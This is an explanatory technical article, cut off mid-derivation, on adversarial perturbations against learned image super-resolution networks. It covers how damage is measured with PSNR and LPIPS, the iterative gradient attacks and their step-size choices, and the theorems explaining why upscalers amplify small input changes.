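# Adversarial perturbations against learned super-resolution networks

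## What a learned upscaler does and how damage to it is measured

An adversarial perturbation against a super-resolution network is a small, deliberately computed change to an image. The change is hardly visible in the original but spoils the enlarged copy that the network makes. Super-resolution is the task of turning a small image, the low-resolution input, into a larger one with more detail. Networks trained for this task are called super-resolution models, or upscalers. *Real-Time Single Image and Video Super-Resolution* (2016) lists television, medical and satellite imaging, face recognition and surveillance among the uses of super-resolution, and in most of these people act on what the enlarged image shows.

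### Why the detail has to come from the network

Many different large images shrink to the same small one. At fourfold enlargement, the usual setting in this research, each side of the image becomes four times as long, so the network produces sixteen pixels for every one it receives. If shrinking averages each block of sixteen pixels, a mid-grey pixel in the small image could come from a patch of plain grey wall, a fine black-and-white weave, or a sharp edge between black and white. The neighbouring pixels narrow the possibilities but often leave more than one.

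*Real-Time Single Image and Video Super-Resolution* attributes the loss of information in a small image to filtering out high frequencies (rapid changes between neighbouring pixels) and then discarding pixels. This process has no inverse, so any upscaler has to choose one of the many large images that could have produced the small one.

A learned upscaler chooses what detail to add based on its training. Developers shrink a large photograph, run the small copy through the network and adjust the network's weights so that the output moves closer to the original. After many such pairs, the weights encode which fine textures tend to go with which coarse patterns. The network uses these associations to guess the detail in a new picture, and the guess is usually good.

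### Kinds of upscaler

Bicubic interpolation uses a fixed formula, with no learning, to compute each new pixel as a weighted sum of nearby input pixels. It adds no new texture. Ledig, Theis and colleagues note in *Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) that filters of this type are fast but usually leave textures too smooth. A convolutional network is a stack of layers, each of which computes its values from small neighbourhoods in the layer before. SRCNN, an early convolutional upscaler, surpassed bicubic interpolation after only a few training iterations, according to *Image Super-Resolution Using Deep Convolutional Networks* (2015).

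The obvious way to train such a network is to penalise the pixel-by-pixel difference between its output and the original photograph. The drawback, as Ledig and colleagues explain, is that the expected squared error is smallest at the average of all the plausible answers. If the stripes on a piece of cloth could equally well run dark-light or light-dark, the output with the lowest expected error is grey.

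Three networks trained for pixel accuracy appear often in the attack literature. EDSR is a very large convolutional network. RCAN adds a mechanism that gives some internal features more weight than others. RRDB is named after its building block, which *ESRGAN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) introduced.

ESRGAN is the RRDB network with a second round of training. Wang and colleagues first trained the network for pixel accuracy, then trained it further alongside a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell real photographs from upscaled ones while the upscaler learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. In the second round, pixel error has a weight of only 0.01, against 1 for a term that compares images using features from an image-recognition network. The output has sharper and more natural-looking texture, but its pixel values tend to be further from the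 true ones. Because ESRGAN and RRDB share one architecture, any difference in how they respond to an attack must come from the training.

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2019) attacked these four networks and four others in *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution Against Adversarial Attacks*, all at fourfold enlargement and with weights supplied by the original developers. The other four were EDSR-baseline, a smaller EDSR; 4PP-EUSR, which aims at both pixel accuracy and natural appearance; and CARN and CARN-M, light networks designed for limited computing power.

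| Model | Parameters (millions) | Convolutional layers | Discriminator used in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDSR | 43.1 | 69 | no |
| EDSR-baseline | 1.5 | 37 | no |
| RCAN | 15.6 | 815 | no |
| RRDB | 16.7 | 351 | no |
| ESRGAN | 16.7 | 351 | yes |
| 4PP-EUSR | 6.3 | 95 | yes |
| CARN | 1.1 | 34 | no |
| CARN-M | 0.3 | 43 | no |

Later upscalers have moved beyond purely convolutional designs. Transformer models use attention, which lets the network draw on distant parts of the image when it fills in a given spot. Diffusion models start from random noise and remove it step by step, guided by the low-resolution input, as *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes. Arbitrary-scale models treat the image as a continuous function of position. An encoder turns the input into features, and a second, smaller network returns a colour for any coordinate, so a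 single model can enlarge an image by a factor of 2, 30 or a non-integer value in between.

None of these designs removes the guesswork. *When Latents Forget Pixels* (2026) studies a diffusion-transformer upscaler with no attacker present, and is largely about detail that looks plausible but contradicts the input.

### The attack and the attacker

*When deep fool meets deep prior* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced the first attack on an upscaler. It perturbed low-resolution inputs to mislead whatever system processed the enlarged image next, such as a classifier or a captioning program. A year later, Choi and colleagues studied how badly an attack could degrade the enlarged image itself, and most later work follows their set-up. The topic stayed small for some time. *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning* (Mohus and Li, 2023) reviewed four earlier surveys of security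 in machine learning and found that none covered super-resolution.

Most of what people know about adversarial perturbations comes from classifiers, where the attacker wants a wrong label and a researcher can report the share of images on which the attack worked. An upscaler outputs another image instead of a label. Every perturbation changes that image by some amount, so success is a matter of degree, and researchers must choose how much damage counts as success. *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack against Arbitrary-scale Super-resolution* (Huang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks on upscalers as targeting image quality more than meaning.

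In symbols, let X₀ be the clean low-resolution input, X the attacked one and f the upscaler. The attacker looks for the X that maximises

‖f(X) − f(X₀)‖₂, subject to |X − X₀| ≤ ε at every pixel.

The first expression is the overall distance between the two enlarged images. The perturbation budget, ε, is the most that any pixel value may change. Choi and colleagues, who write it as α, tried six budgets from 1/255 to 32/255 of the full brightness range. A budget of 8/255, about 3 per cent of the range, has become a common choice.

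The standard attacker is a white-box attacker, meaning someone who has the model's weights and can compute its gradients (how the output would change with each input pixel). This assumption is more realistic for upscalers than for many other systems, because developers often publish their weights, and an attacker can use those weights to target anyone who runs the model unchanged. The attacker must also be able to alter the small image before it reaches the upscaler. The attacker could be the image's owner. Huang and colleagues suggest that a picture agency could perturb its own low-resolution previews so that nobody can enlarge them into a free copy.

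Two recent papers study attackers who change something other than the low-resolution input. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution* (2026) presents AdvSR, which hides the attack in the upscaler's weights. *RefSR-Adv* (Dai and Jiang, 2026) attacks upscalers that take a second, high-resolution picture as a source of texture, and it perturbs only that picture. Both papers' results are useful for comparison, but they don't measure what a change to the low-resolution input can do.

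### PSNR and the amplification factor

Nearly all of this research reports damage as PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure in decibels of how close two images are. To compute it, take the difference between the two images at every pixel, square the differences, average them and take the square root. The result is the root-mean-square error (RMSE), or the typical pixel error. Then

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(MAX / RMSE),

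where MAX is the largest possible pixel value, 255 for ordinary images. Higher means closer, and identical images have an infinite PSNR. At 40 dB the typical error is about 2.6 brightness levels out of 255, at 30 dB about 8, and at 20 dB about 25. Each loss of 6 dB roughly doubles the error.

Choi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Adversarially Robust Deep Image Super-Resolution using Entropy Regularization* why evaluating an attack takes two such measurements, one between the clean and attacked inputs and one between the two outputs. They argue that an attack on a more robust model tends to perturb the input more but damage the output less. The output measurement alone would not show the larger input perturbation.

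The 2019 study offers a good case to work through. On Set5, a standard test set of five images, the attack on EDSR with a budget of 8/255 gave an input PSNR of 41.37 dB and an output PSNR of 17.05 dB. Turning the formula round:

- input error = 255 / 10^(41.37/20) ≈ 2.2 levels
- output error = 255 / 10^(17.05/20) ≈ 36 levels

The typical pixel error thus grew by a factor of about 16, a ratio called the amplification factor. An upscaler that repeated each input pixel sixteen times would have an amplification factor of exactly 1, since every error would keep its original size. The typical input change, 2.2 levels, is about a quarter of the 8 levels the budget allows.

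Choi and colleagues average the PSNR over the images in a set, and PSNR is logarithmic, so the figure of 16 is the geometric mean of the five images' amplification factors. It is only approximate for a single image, whose factor may be much higher or lower.

Comparing models by amplification factor instead of output PSNR can also reverse their ranking. Huang and colleagues attacked two arbitrary-scale models, LIIF and CiaoSR, with the same budget of 8/255 on the hundred photographs of the B100 test set (also called BSD100). At fourfold enlargement, the output PSNR was 16.62 dB for LIIF and 12.35 dB for CiaoSR, so CiaoSR's output was much worse. But the attack also changed CiaoSR's input more, with an input PSNR of 32.80 dB against 38.36 dB for LIIF. The amplification factors work out to about 12 for LIIF and 10.5 for CiaoSR, so CiaoSR was slightly steadier per unit of change in the input.

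### Two comparisons that give different numbers

All the output figures so far compare the attacked output with the clean output, the image that the same upscaler makes from the unperturbed input. Dai and Jiang instead compare the attacked output with the true high-resolution photograph, and also report the clean output's score against that photograph. For DATSR, a transformer model, the score on the CUFED5 test set fell from 27.76 dB for the clean output to 17.12 dB for the attacked output.

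Numbers from the two comparisons are not directly comparable. An attack that has no effect gives an infinite PSNR in the first comparison, but in the second it gives the upscaler's normal score, which is often not very high. For example, the 2026 diffusion transformer in *When Latents Forget Pixels* reaches 25.89 dB on the DIV2K test set without any attack. So 26 dB may mean visible damage in one paper and normal operation in another.

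In a hypothetical case, an upscaler's clean output scores 28 dB against the truth, and an attack moves the output to 30 dB from the clean version. If the two errors are unrelated, their squares add, and the attacked output scores about 25.9 dB against the truth. The result is 30 dB by one paper's measure and a drop of about 2 dB by the other's. When the damage is heavy, the two measures nearly agree, because the attack's error is much larger than the upscaler's own. An attack at 17 dB from the clean output would score about 16.7 dB against the truth.

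Attackers work with the clean output because they rarely have the true photograph. Dai and Jiang also use the clean output as a stand-in while they compute the perturbation, and use the true photograph only for scoring. Comparing against the clean output also separates the damage done by the attack from the errors the upscaler would have made anyway, but it does not measure how good the upscaling is. In the 2019 study, bicubic interpolation scores as very robust, although its enlargements of clean inputs are worse than those of the learned models.

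A diffusion model's output depends on random noise, so two runs on the same clean input can differ. Unless the experimenter fixes the noise, some of the damage measured by comparing the attacked output with the clean one is due to this random variation.

### What a viewer would notice

PSNR treats all pixel errors alike, although people notice some more than others. It is also a problematic measure of this attack because the attack directly optimises it. The attack maximises the squared distance between the outputs, which is equivalent to minimising PSNR.

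For input images, Choi and colleagues rely on a rule of thumb, taken from a paper on image encryption, that two images with a PSNR above 30 dB look identical. Every perturbation within the usual budget of 8 levels per pixel passes this test, whether or not it is visible. If no pixel changes by more than 8 levels, the root-mean-square error cannot exceed 8 levels, so the PSNR cannot fall below 30.07 dB.

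LPIPS offers a partial check. It measures the distance between two images in the features of a neural network and was designed to follow human judgement. A higher score means the images are less alike. In Huang and colleagues' attack on LIIF, the LPIPS distance was 0.037 between the clean and attacked inputs and 0.578 between their fourfold outputs. PSNR and LPIPS agree in that case, but not always. As enlargement increased from threefold to eighteenfold, the output PSNR rose by 1 dB, which suggests slightly less damage, while LPIPS rose from 0.573 to 0.630, which suggests more.

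Huang and colleagues also showed sixty participants ten pairs of inputs and ten pairs of upscaled images, and asked them to pick the better image in each pair or decline to choose. For the inputs, 44 per cent of the answers were undecided, 29 per cent favoured the attacked image and 27 per cent the clean one, which is about what guessing would produce. For the upscaled images, 84 per cent favoured the clean version. This is better evidence than any decibel threshold that the change to the input is hard to see but the damage to the output is visible. However, the participants judged only quality, and were not asked whether the two inputs were different, as a suspicious viewer would ask.

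## How the perturbation is computed

Nearly all white-box attacks on upscalers use the network's gradients to shift every pixel in the direction that increases the damage, usually over many steps. The attacks differ in how they measure damage, where they start and how far they move the pixels at each step. These choices can change the measured damage by several decibels.

### A single step

Let D(X) be the distance between the attacked and clean outputs, ‖f(X) − f(X₀)‖₂. Its gradient has one entry for every pixel value in the input, and the entry gᵢ gives the rate at which the damage rises as value i gets brighter. For a small change δ,

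D(X + δ) ≈ D(X) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_Nδ_N.

The perturbation budget limits each δᵢ separately to the range from −ε to +ε, so the attacker can maximise each term on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is +ε, and if it is negative, the best choice is −ε. The best perturbation is therefore

δ = ε · sign(g),

and it raises the damage by about ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_N|). This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for classifiers.

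A pixel with a small gradient entry moves as far as one with a large entry, because the budget limits each pixel separately. If the budget instead limited the sum of the squared changes, the best move would be proportional to the gradient. A colour image of 80 by 120 pixels has 28,800 values, and under the sign rule every one of them adds to the damage. With random noise of the same size, some changes would add to the damage and others would reduce it, so most of the effect would cancel.

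A single step relies on a formula that is accurate only for small changes. An upscaler is not linear, so its gradient varies with the pixel values. A direction that was right at the start may be wrong once the pixels have changed by eight brightness levels.

### Many small steps

The usual remedy is to take a small step, recompute the gradient and step again. Kurakin and colleagues developed this method for classifiers as iterative FGSM, or I-FGSM, and Choi and colleagues adapted it to upscalers in 2019. With brightness on a scale from 0 to 1 and T steps in total, their update is

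X̃ₙ₊₁ = clip₀,₁( Xₙ + (ε/T) · sign(∇D(Xₙ)) )

Xₙ₊₁ = X₀ + clip₋ε,ε( X̃ₙ₊₁ − X₀ ).

The clip function with limits a and b replaces any value below a with a and any value above b with b. The first line moves every pixel by ε/T and keeps it within the valid brightness range. If a pixel then differs from its original value by more than ε, the second line reduces the difference to ε.

With these settings, the second clip has no effect, because T steps of size ε/T cannot add up to more than ε. It becomes necessary when the steps are larger or when the attack doesn't start from the clean image.

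Choi and colleagues took 50 steps at each of their six budgets and tested the attack on Set5, Set14 (14 images) and BSD100. Each attacked image requires 50 runs of the network and 50 gradient computations.

At a budget of 8/255, each of the 50 steps moves a pixel by only 0.16 of a brightness level, so the attack has to work with fractional values. Ordinary image files store whole levels, and Choi and colleagues describe no rounding step. At a budget of 1/255, rounding would restore the original value of any pixel that ended up less than half a level from it. The results for the smallest budgets may therefore apply only to an attacker who can pass fractional values straight to the upscaler.

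The same update works with other measures of damage. Choi and colleagues' partial attack can change only the central quarter of the image and measures damage only outside that region. In *Fast Bayesian Uncertainty Estimation and Reduction of Batch Normalized Single Image Super-Resolution*, Kar and Biswas (2021) tested their own model with both the ordinary and partial attacks. An attacker can also average the damage over many images to find one universal perturbation, or reverse the sign of the step to move the output towards a chosen target image.

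### Why the first step has no direction

There is a difficulty with measuring damage as distance from the clean output. Let J be the table of derivatives of every output pixel with respect to every input pixel. The gradient of the distance is then

∇D(X) = Jᵀ( f(X) − f(X₀) ) / ‖f(X) − f(X₀)‖₂.

At the clean image, f(X) and f(X₀) are the same, so the numerator and denominator in the gradient of the distance are both zero and the gradient is undefined. Squaring the distance removes the fraction, but the gradient is then exactly zero, because the squared distance is at its minimum there.

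The gradient is zero at the clean image, and the sign of zero is zero, so an FGSM step leaves the image unchanged. Repeating the step does not help, because each step starts from the same image.

Taken literally, the 2019 equations have this problem, because they start from the clean image and Choi and colleagues mention no random start. But their attack clearly worked, so something in the program must have given it an initial direction. Tiny rounding differences between two runs of the same network would be enough, because the sign rule turns even a very small gradient into a full step. Checking the official code, tf-sr-attack on Choi's GitHub account (idearibosome), would settle the question.

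The standard solution is to start from a randomly perturbed copy of the image, as projected gradient descent (PGD) usually does. Near the clean image, f(X₀ + δ) − f(X₀) is approximately Jδ, so the gradient points along JᵀJδ. Multiplying by JᵀJ strengthens the parts of δ that the upscaler amplifies most. Random noise contains a little of almost every pattern, and repeated steps strengthen the patterns that grow most in the output.

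Another solution is to measure the distance from the true high-resolution photograph. The upscaler's clean output never matches the photograph exactly, so the distance starts above zero and its gradient is nonzero. However, the attacker needs the photograph, and the first step increases errors the upscaler was already making, which may not be the errors it is most prone to.

Choi and colleagues (2020) also ran PGD and one-step FGSM on six upscalers and report results similar to those of I-FGSM. The FGSM runs can't have both used distance from the clean output as the objective and started exactly at the clean image, but Choi and colleagues do not explain what they did instead.

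### Three steps on three pixels

A toy upscaler shows how the steps work. Take a row of three pixels with brightness 100, 5 and 60. The toy sharpens the row by adding to each pixel its difference from each neighbour, so its outputs are

y₁ = 2x₁ − x₂, y₂ = 3x₂ − x₁ − x₃, y₃ = 2x₃ − x₂.

(A real upscaler would also produce more pixels than it received. Copying each output several times would multiply all the distances equally and leave the signs alone, so the example leaves that out. It also ignores the limits on output brightness.)

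Let the budget be 8 levels and the step 4 levels, and suppose a random start changes the three pixels by +3, 0 and −1. The outputs then change by 6, −2 and −2. To get the gradient, multiply these output changes by the toy's coefficients:

- first pixel: 2 × 6 − (−2) = 14
- middle pixel: −6 + 3 × (−2) − (−2) = −10
- last pixel: −(−2) + 2 × (−2) = −2

These are the gradients of half the squared distance, which have the same signs as those of the distance itself. The first pixel goes up by 4 levels and the other two go down by 4.

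| | Change to the three pixels | Direction of the next step | Input distance | Output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | +3, 0, −1 | up, down, down | 3.2 | 6.6 |
| After step 1 | +7, −4, −5 | up, down, up | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| After step 2 | +8, −5, −1 | up, down, up | 9.5 | 30.6 |
| After step 3 | +8, −5, +3 | up, down, up | 9.9 | 35.2 |

Both clips act in step 2. The first pixel would have reached 111, 11 levels above its original value, so the budget clip lowers it to 108. The middle pixel would have fallen to −3, so the brightness clip sets it to 0. The last pixel changes direction because its gradient is now positive.

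Step 2 keeps the overall size of the input change the same but increases the output distance by 30 per cent. The increase comes entirely from how the changes are arranged. The steps are moving the pixels towards an alternating pattern, and a sharpener exaggerates differences between neighbouring pixels.

After two more steps the changes settle at +8, −5 and +8, with an output distance of 42.9. The opposite pattern, −8, +8 and −8, gives a larger distance of 52.5, because the dark middle pixel has more room to brighten than to darken. An attack that started from −3, 0 and +1 would have reached it, so a careful attacker runs the attack from several random starts and keeps the most damaging result.

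### Attacking a model that can enlarge by any factor

The 2019 attack needs the whole enlarged image at every step. For a model with a fixed factor of 4 this is affordable, but arbitrary-scale models can enlarge by a factor of 30. Their encoder runs only once, but their second network runs once for each output pixel, and the number of these runs, or queries, grows with the square of the enlargement factor. (Huang and colleagues call the growth exponential, which overstates it.)

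The inputs that Huang and colleagues made from B100 measure about 89 by 110 pixels. Enlarging one fourfold takes about 157,000 queries, and enlarging it thirtyfold takes 8.8 million. The attack has to keep the intermediate results of every query in memory to compute the gradient. On a graphics card with 48 GB of memory, the full attack already failed to produce a result for Set14 at eightfold enlargement.

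Their alternative, SIAGT, compares the clean and attacked images at a limited sample of points. It works as follows:

1. Divide the continuous image into blocks, one for each pixel of the low-resolution input.
2. Choose four random coordinates in each block.
3. Query the model for the colours at those coordinates, for both the clean input and the attacked one.
4. Take the distance between the two sets of colours as the damage, and update the input by its sign gradient.

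This takes about 39,000 queries per image on B100, whatever the enlargement factor. Computing the full output at twofold enlargement would take the same number, since it also has four pixels for each input pixel. At thirtyfold, it would take 225 times as many. The attacker also does not need to know which factor the user will choose.

Sampling works because nearby coordinates depend on the same encoder features, so a perturbation that changes the colour at one point usually changes the colours around it too. The attacker also controls only the pixels of the small input, so after enough sample points, each new one adds little information about how to change those pixels.

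The measurements on LIIF fit this explanation. With one coordinate per block, the output PSNR on B100 at fourfold enlargement was 17.07 dB. Four coordinates per block lowered it to 16.62 dB and used 4.5 GB of memory, while sixteen lowered it only to 16.52 dB and used 10.6 GB. Huang and colleagues also reduced the number of blocks until only about six covered the whole image, with one coordinate in each, and the output PSNR still fell to 26.57 dB.

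The total number of points seems to matter more than their arrangement. Twenty-four blocks with four coordinates each gave 21.91 dB, and ninety-six blocks with one coordinate each gave 21.94 dB. The part of the image the points come from also matters. Points from smooth areas did almost as much damage as points chosen at random (16.84 against 16.70 dB), but points from detailed areas did less (18.96 dB).

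SIAGT is nearly as effective as the full attack. On B100 at fourfold enlargement, SIAGT reached 16.62 dB and the full attack 16.37 dB, which means SIAGT's output error was about 3 per cent smaller. The largest gap in the comparison was 0.79 dB, on the Urban100 test set at eightfold enlargement. More than half of that gap comes from an extra loss term that SIAGT uses to help the perturbation damage other models; without this term, the gap was 0.31 dB.

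The extra term may also help with the zero gradient at the start, because it measures colour differences between neighbouring points in the attacked output, which are not zero at the clean image. But the version without the term also worked, so its first direction must have come from something else.

An attack with the complete loss took an average of 4.6 seconds per B100 image on LIIF and 17 seconds on CiaoSR, a slower model that uses attention. SIAGT requires a model that can return the colour at any coordinate, so it does not work on fixed-scale upscalers.

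### Attacking the internal features

Another way to save work is to attack the features inside the network instead of its output. Huang and colleagues tried this on LIIF by maximising the change in the encoder's features, without querying the second network. The attack was weaker than SIAGT, with an output PSNR of 19.17 dB rather than 16.62 dB on B100 at fourfold enlargement. A large change in the features does little harm unless the rest of the model turns it into a large change in colour.

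Ganeshan and colleagues developed a more elaborate version, the feature disruptive attack, and Choi and colleagues tested it on six upscalers in 2020. At each position in an image, a network layer holds many feature values, one for each channel. The attack computes their mean and divides the values into those below the mean and those above it. It then maximises

log ‖values below the mean‖₂ − log ‖values above the mean‖₂,

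with each group taken over the whole layer. This raises the weak features and suppresses the strong ones, so the differences that told later layers what was at that position become smaller.

Suppose one position has the four values 1, 2, 5 and 8, with a mean of 4. The two values below the mean have a norm of 2.24 and the two above it have a norm of 9.43, so the objective is −1.44 with natural logarithms. If the attack changes the values to 2, 3, 5 and 6, the mean is still 4 but the objective rises to −0.77.

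This objective does not use the clean output, so it generally has a usable gradient at the clean image and needs no random start. It also works on networks with any kind of output.

Choi and colleagues ran the feature disruptive attack with the same 50 steps of ε/50 as I-FGSM. As expected, I-FGSM lowered the output PSNR more, since it directly optimises the distance that PSNR measures. At a budget of 4/255, the feature disruptive attack left the smaller version of EDSR with an output PSNR of 31.65 dB. A comparison using LPIPS or human judges might have given a different result, but the study reports neither.

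### How far to move in each step

With steps of ε/T, a pixel can reach the edge of its budget only if its gradient keeps the same sign in all T steps. Each step in the wrong direction also cancels a step in the right one. A pixel that moves up 32 times and down 18 times over 50 steps ends only 14 steps from where it began, or 28 per cent of its budget. The typical input change in the 2019 attack on EDSR was very close to this, at 2.2 levels out of a possible 8. Sign changes are probably the main reason that attack used so little of its budget, though pixels near black or white also have less room to move.

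Huang and colleagues ran an ablation that varied only the step size. They ran SIAGT on LIIF with the B100 images and a budget of 8/255. The first version used steps of ε/T, which they describe as the standard choice for PGD. The second used the full budget ε in every step. The third used ε/t, where t is the number of the current step, so the steps shrink from ε to ε/2, ε/3 and so on.

| Step size | Input PSNR (dB) | Output PSNR, ×8 (dB) | Output PSNR, ×30 (dB) | Amplification factor, ×8 |
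|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε/T | 38.91 | 22.87 | 23.35 | 6.3 |
| ε | 37.69 | 25.22 | 25.29 | 4.2 |
| ε/t | 38.36 | 17.07 | 17.75 | 11.6 |

At eightfold enlargement, switching from ε/T to ε/t lowered the output PSNR by 5.8 dB, which nearly doubles the output error, while the typical input change grew by only about 7 per cent. Unused budget therefore explains little of the extra damage, most of which came from finding a better pattern, as in step 2 of the toy example.

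Steps of the full budget, ε, changed the input most and damaged the output least. A pixel that moves by ε at every step can only take a few values, so the pixels cannot converge on a coordinated pattern. Shrinking steps avoid this problem and can still correct early errors. If the first step pushes a pixel to the wrong edge of its budget, the next ten can move it to the opposite edge. With 50 equal steps of ε/50, a pixel that moves in the wrong direction for the first ten steps can reach at most 60 per cent of the budget in the right direction.

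The ablation does not test an intermediate fixed step, somewhat larger than ε/T, such as 3ε/T. Huang and colleagues also do not report the number of steps. Their results are good evidence that ε/T was a poor choice for this attack, but do not establish that ε/t is the best.

### What this means for older robustness figures

Choi and colleagues used steps of ε/50 in their I-FGSM tests in both 2019 and 2020. A stronger attack may do more damage, so their output PSNRs are best read as upper limits on the worst-case PSNR.

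It is harder to judge how far below the old figures the correct values would be. Subtracting 5.8 dB from every old figure would be a mistake, because the 2019 attack was already fairly strong against EDSR. Even with the small steps, it lowered that model's output to 16.14 dB on BSD100 at a budget of 8/255.

The full-output attack that Huang and colleagues used as their baseline reached 16.55 dB on LIIF at eightfold enlargement, far below the 22.87 dB that SIAGT reached with steps of ε/T. They do not state the baseline's step size. They may have given it the shrinking steps too, which would make it stronger than the attack Choi and colleagues published in 2019. Or it may have used ε/T, and small steps work better with the full output. SIAGT relies on random coordinates, and if it draws new ones at every step, its gradients will be noisier and their signs will change more often, so small steps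 would hurt it much more than the full-output attack.

If the second explanation is right, the old figures may be close to the true worst case. Rerunning the 2019 attack on EDSR with steps of ε/t would settle the question and take no more computation than the original experiment.

The budgets may not match either. Huang and colleagues note that LIIF takes brightness values from −1 to 1, twice the usual range of 0 to 1. Unless they rescaled the budget, 8/255 on that range is only 4 ordinary brightness levels. Their measurements suggest that they did not rescale it. At a budget of 1/255, LIIF's typical input change was 0.47 levels, just under the half level that an unscaled budget would allow. For CiaoSR at 8/255, the typical change was 5.8 levels, which would be impossible with a limit of 4. LIIF was therefore probably attacked with half the budget used on CiaoSR and the 2019 models, which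 makes it look more robust than it would under the same limit.

Step size matters most when researchers compare models or test defences. If a model's gradient signs change often, an attack that takes small equal steps makes little progress, and the model looks robust even if a better attack would succeed. A defence that only made the signs less stable would likewise raise the output PSNR without removing the patterns that the upscaler amplifies.

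## Why a small change in the input becomes a large artefact

An upscaler passes some patterns in its input through almost unchanged and amplifies others many times over. An attack produces large artefacts by putting its whole perturbation budget into the patterns that the network amplifies most. Some amplification is necessary, because an upscaler has to amplify faint detail to restore it, but existing networks probably amplify more than the task requires.

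### Gain depends on the pattern

For very small changes, an upscaler acts like a matrix, namely its table of derivatives J, also called the Jacobian.

Every such matrix has a set of input patterns, at right angles to one another, that it multiplies by fixed amounts called singular values. Any change to the input is a mixture of these patterns. The toy upscaler with three pixels, which adds to each pixel its difference from each neighbour, has three of them:

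| Change to the input | Change to the output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| +1, +1, +1 | +1, +1, +1 | 1 |
| +1, 0, −1 | +2, 0, −2 | 2 |
| +1, −2, +1 | +4, −8, +4 | 4 |

Random noise contains, on average, equal amounts of all three patterns, so its typical gain is the root-mean-square of their gains, √((1² + 2² + 4²)/3), or about 2.6. The best perturbation within a budget of 8 levels per pixel is (−8, +8, −8), which has a gain of 3.8. This is slightly below 4 because the highest-gain pattern moves the middle pixel twice as far as its neighbours, while this perturbation moves every pixel by the full 8 levels.

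A real upscaler has tens of thousands of patterns. If only a few have a very high gain, they hardly affect the average gain, so random noise does little harm, but an attacker can still target them. The gap between the effects of random noise and an attack can then be much wider than in the toy example.

At fourfold enlargement, the amplification factor of a pattern is its singular value divided by 4, because the output has sixteen times as many pixels as the input. If the matrix approximation held over the whole budget, EDSR's amplification factor of about 16 would mean its Jacobian has a singular value of at least 64. But the Jacobian changes as the pixel values change, and it differs between images.

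### Why bicubic interpolation cannot amplify much

Bicubic interpolation uses fixed weights, so its worst case is easy to calculate. Along one axis, each new pixel is a weighted sum of four input pixels. Halfway between two input pixels, the weights in the common version are −1/16, 9/16, 9/16 and −1/16. They add up to 1, so interpolation leaves a uniform area unchanged.

The most damaging perturbation raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights. This multiplies the change in each pixel by the sum of the absolute weights, which is at most 1.25. In two dimensions, the weights apply along both axes, so the limit is 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56. Some software uses larger negative weights, which raise the limit to about 1.9.

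If each input pixel changes by at most 8 levels, bicubic interpolation with the common weights cannot change any output pixel by more than 12.5 levels. EDSR's typical error under the same limit was about 36 levels, nearly three times that maximum.

### Restoring faint detail

The same limit stops bicubic interpolation from restoring detail. Suppose a photograph shows cloth with fine stripes that vary 50 levels above and below the average brightness. Shrinking the photograph blurs the stripes and reduces this variation to 5 levels. Bicubic interpolation can bring it back up to at most about 8 levels. To recover the original stripes, an upscaler has to multiply the 5-level variation by ten.

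An attacker can add stripes of 5 levels to a small image of a plain wall, within a budget of 8. If the upscaler has the same tenfold gain there, stripes of 50 levels appear on the wall. In a sense this output is reasonable, since a wall with bold stripes would have produced the same small image.

A network can reduce the risk by using context, for example by amplifying stripes only where the surroundings look like cloth. Its gain then varies across the image. An attacker who can compute gradients can look for areas where the gain is high, or change the surroundings too.

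### Two images that shrink to nearly the same input

*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020; published in *SIAM Review* in 2025) turns this kind of argument into a general theorem about image reconstruction. Its experiments use networks that reconstruct medical scans, but the theorem's assumptions also fit upscalers.

Let A be the operation that shrinks an image. The theorem requires A to be linear, which is true of shrinking by weighted averages if one ignores rounding. The upscaler f must be continuous. Take two large images, x and x′, and a number η, and suppose that:

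- f(Ax) is within η of x, and f(Ax′) is within η of x′
- Ax and Ax′ are within η of each other.

Then, for any ε ≥ η, some change to Ax of size at most ε has a gain of at least

(distance between x and x′ − 2η) / ε.

For example, suppose two large images differ by 100 units, their small versions differ by 1 unit, and the upscaler recovers each large image to within 1 unit. The two outputs must then differ by at least 98 units, so the gain is at least 98.

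Such pairs of images are easy to find because shrinking discards so much information. At fourfold enlargement, fifteen sixteenths of the independent ways to change the large image have no effect on the small one. Combining one of these changes with another that slightly alters the small image gives a pair of the kind the theorem needs.

Gottschling and colleagues demonstrate the effect with a simulated MRI scan. They trained a network to recover two versions of the scan, one with a small tumour and one without. The tumour's trace in the measurements was about 72 times smaller than the tumour. One tiny perturbation made a tumour appear in the healthy scan, and another removed the tumour from the scan that had one. A conventional method without learning was stable, but it missed the tumour.

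Requiring the output to match the input when downscaled would not prevent the high gain, because a network that recovered both images perfectly would meet this requirement and still have it.

The theorem extends to every input in some small ball around Ax. Adding a little noise to a damaging perturbation therefore does not undo the damage, and random noise alone has some chance of causing it. Gottschling and colleagues drew 100 samples of random noise, ran an MRI network on each noisy scan and picked the worst result by eye, which showed a false dark area. The worst of 100 results is not typical, so this is weak evidence about ordinary noise. The theorem does not give the size of the ball, so the chance could be tiny.

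The theorem does not apply to a network that recovers neither image. Training for pixel accuracy encourages a network to return a blurred average of the two, and its gain can then stay low.

### Natural-looking output from a deterministic network

A network whose output must look sharp cannot blur the possible outputs together, so it has to choose one. Suppose a grey patch in the small image is equally likely to come from dark-light or light-dark stripes. A network that draws random numbers can use them to choose. A deterministic network, which always gives the same output for the same input, can produce both versions equally often only if its choice depends on tiny differences between nearly identical grey patches. A tiny change to the input can then flip the stripes.

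Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2023), in *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, proved a general version of this claim. They compare real pairs, each made up of a large image and its small version, with pairs in which the upscaler's output replaces the large image. Let W be the Wasserstein distance between the two collections of pairs, which is roughly the average distance the members of one collection would have to move to turn it into the other. W is small only if the outputs look natural and fit their inputs.

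The theorem assumes that the upscaler is deterministic and that the small image does not fully determine the large one. Under these assumptions there are positive constants m₁ and m₂ such that

Lip(f) ≥ m₁/√W − m₂.

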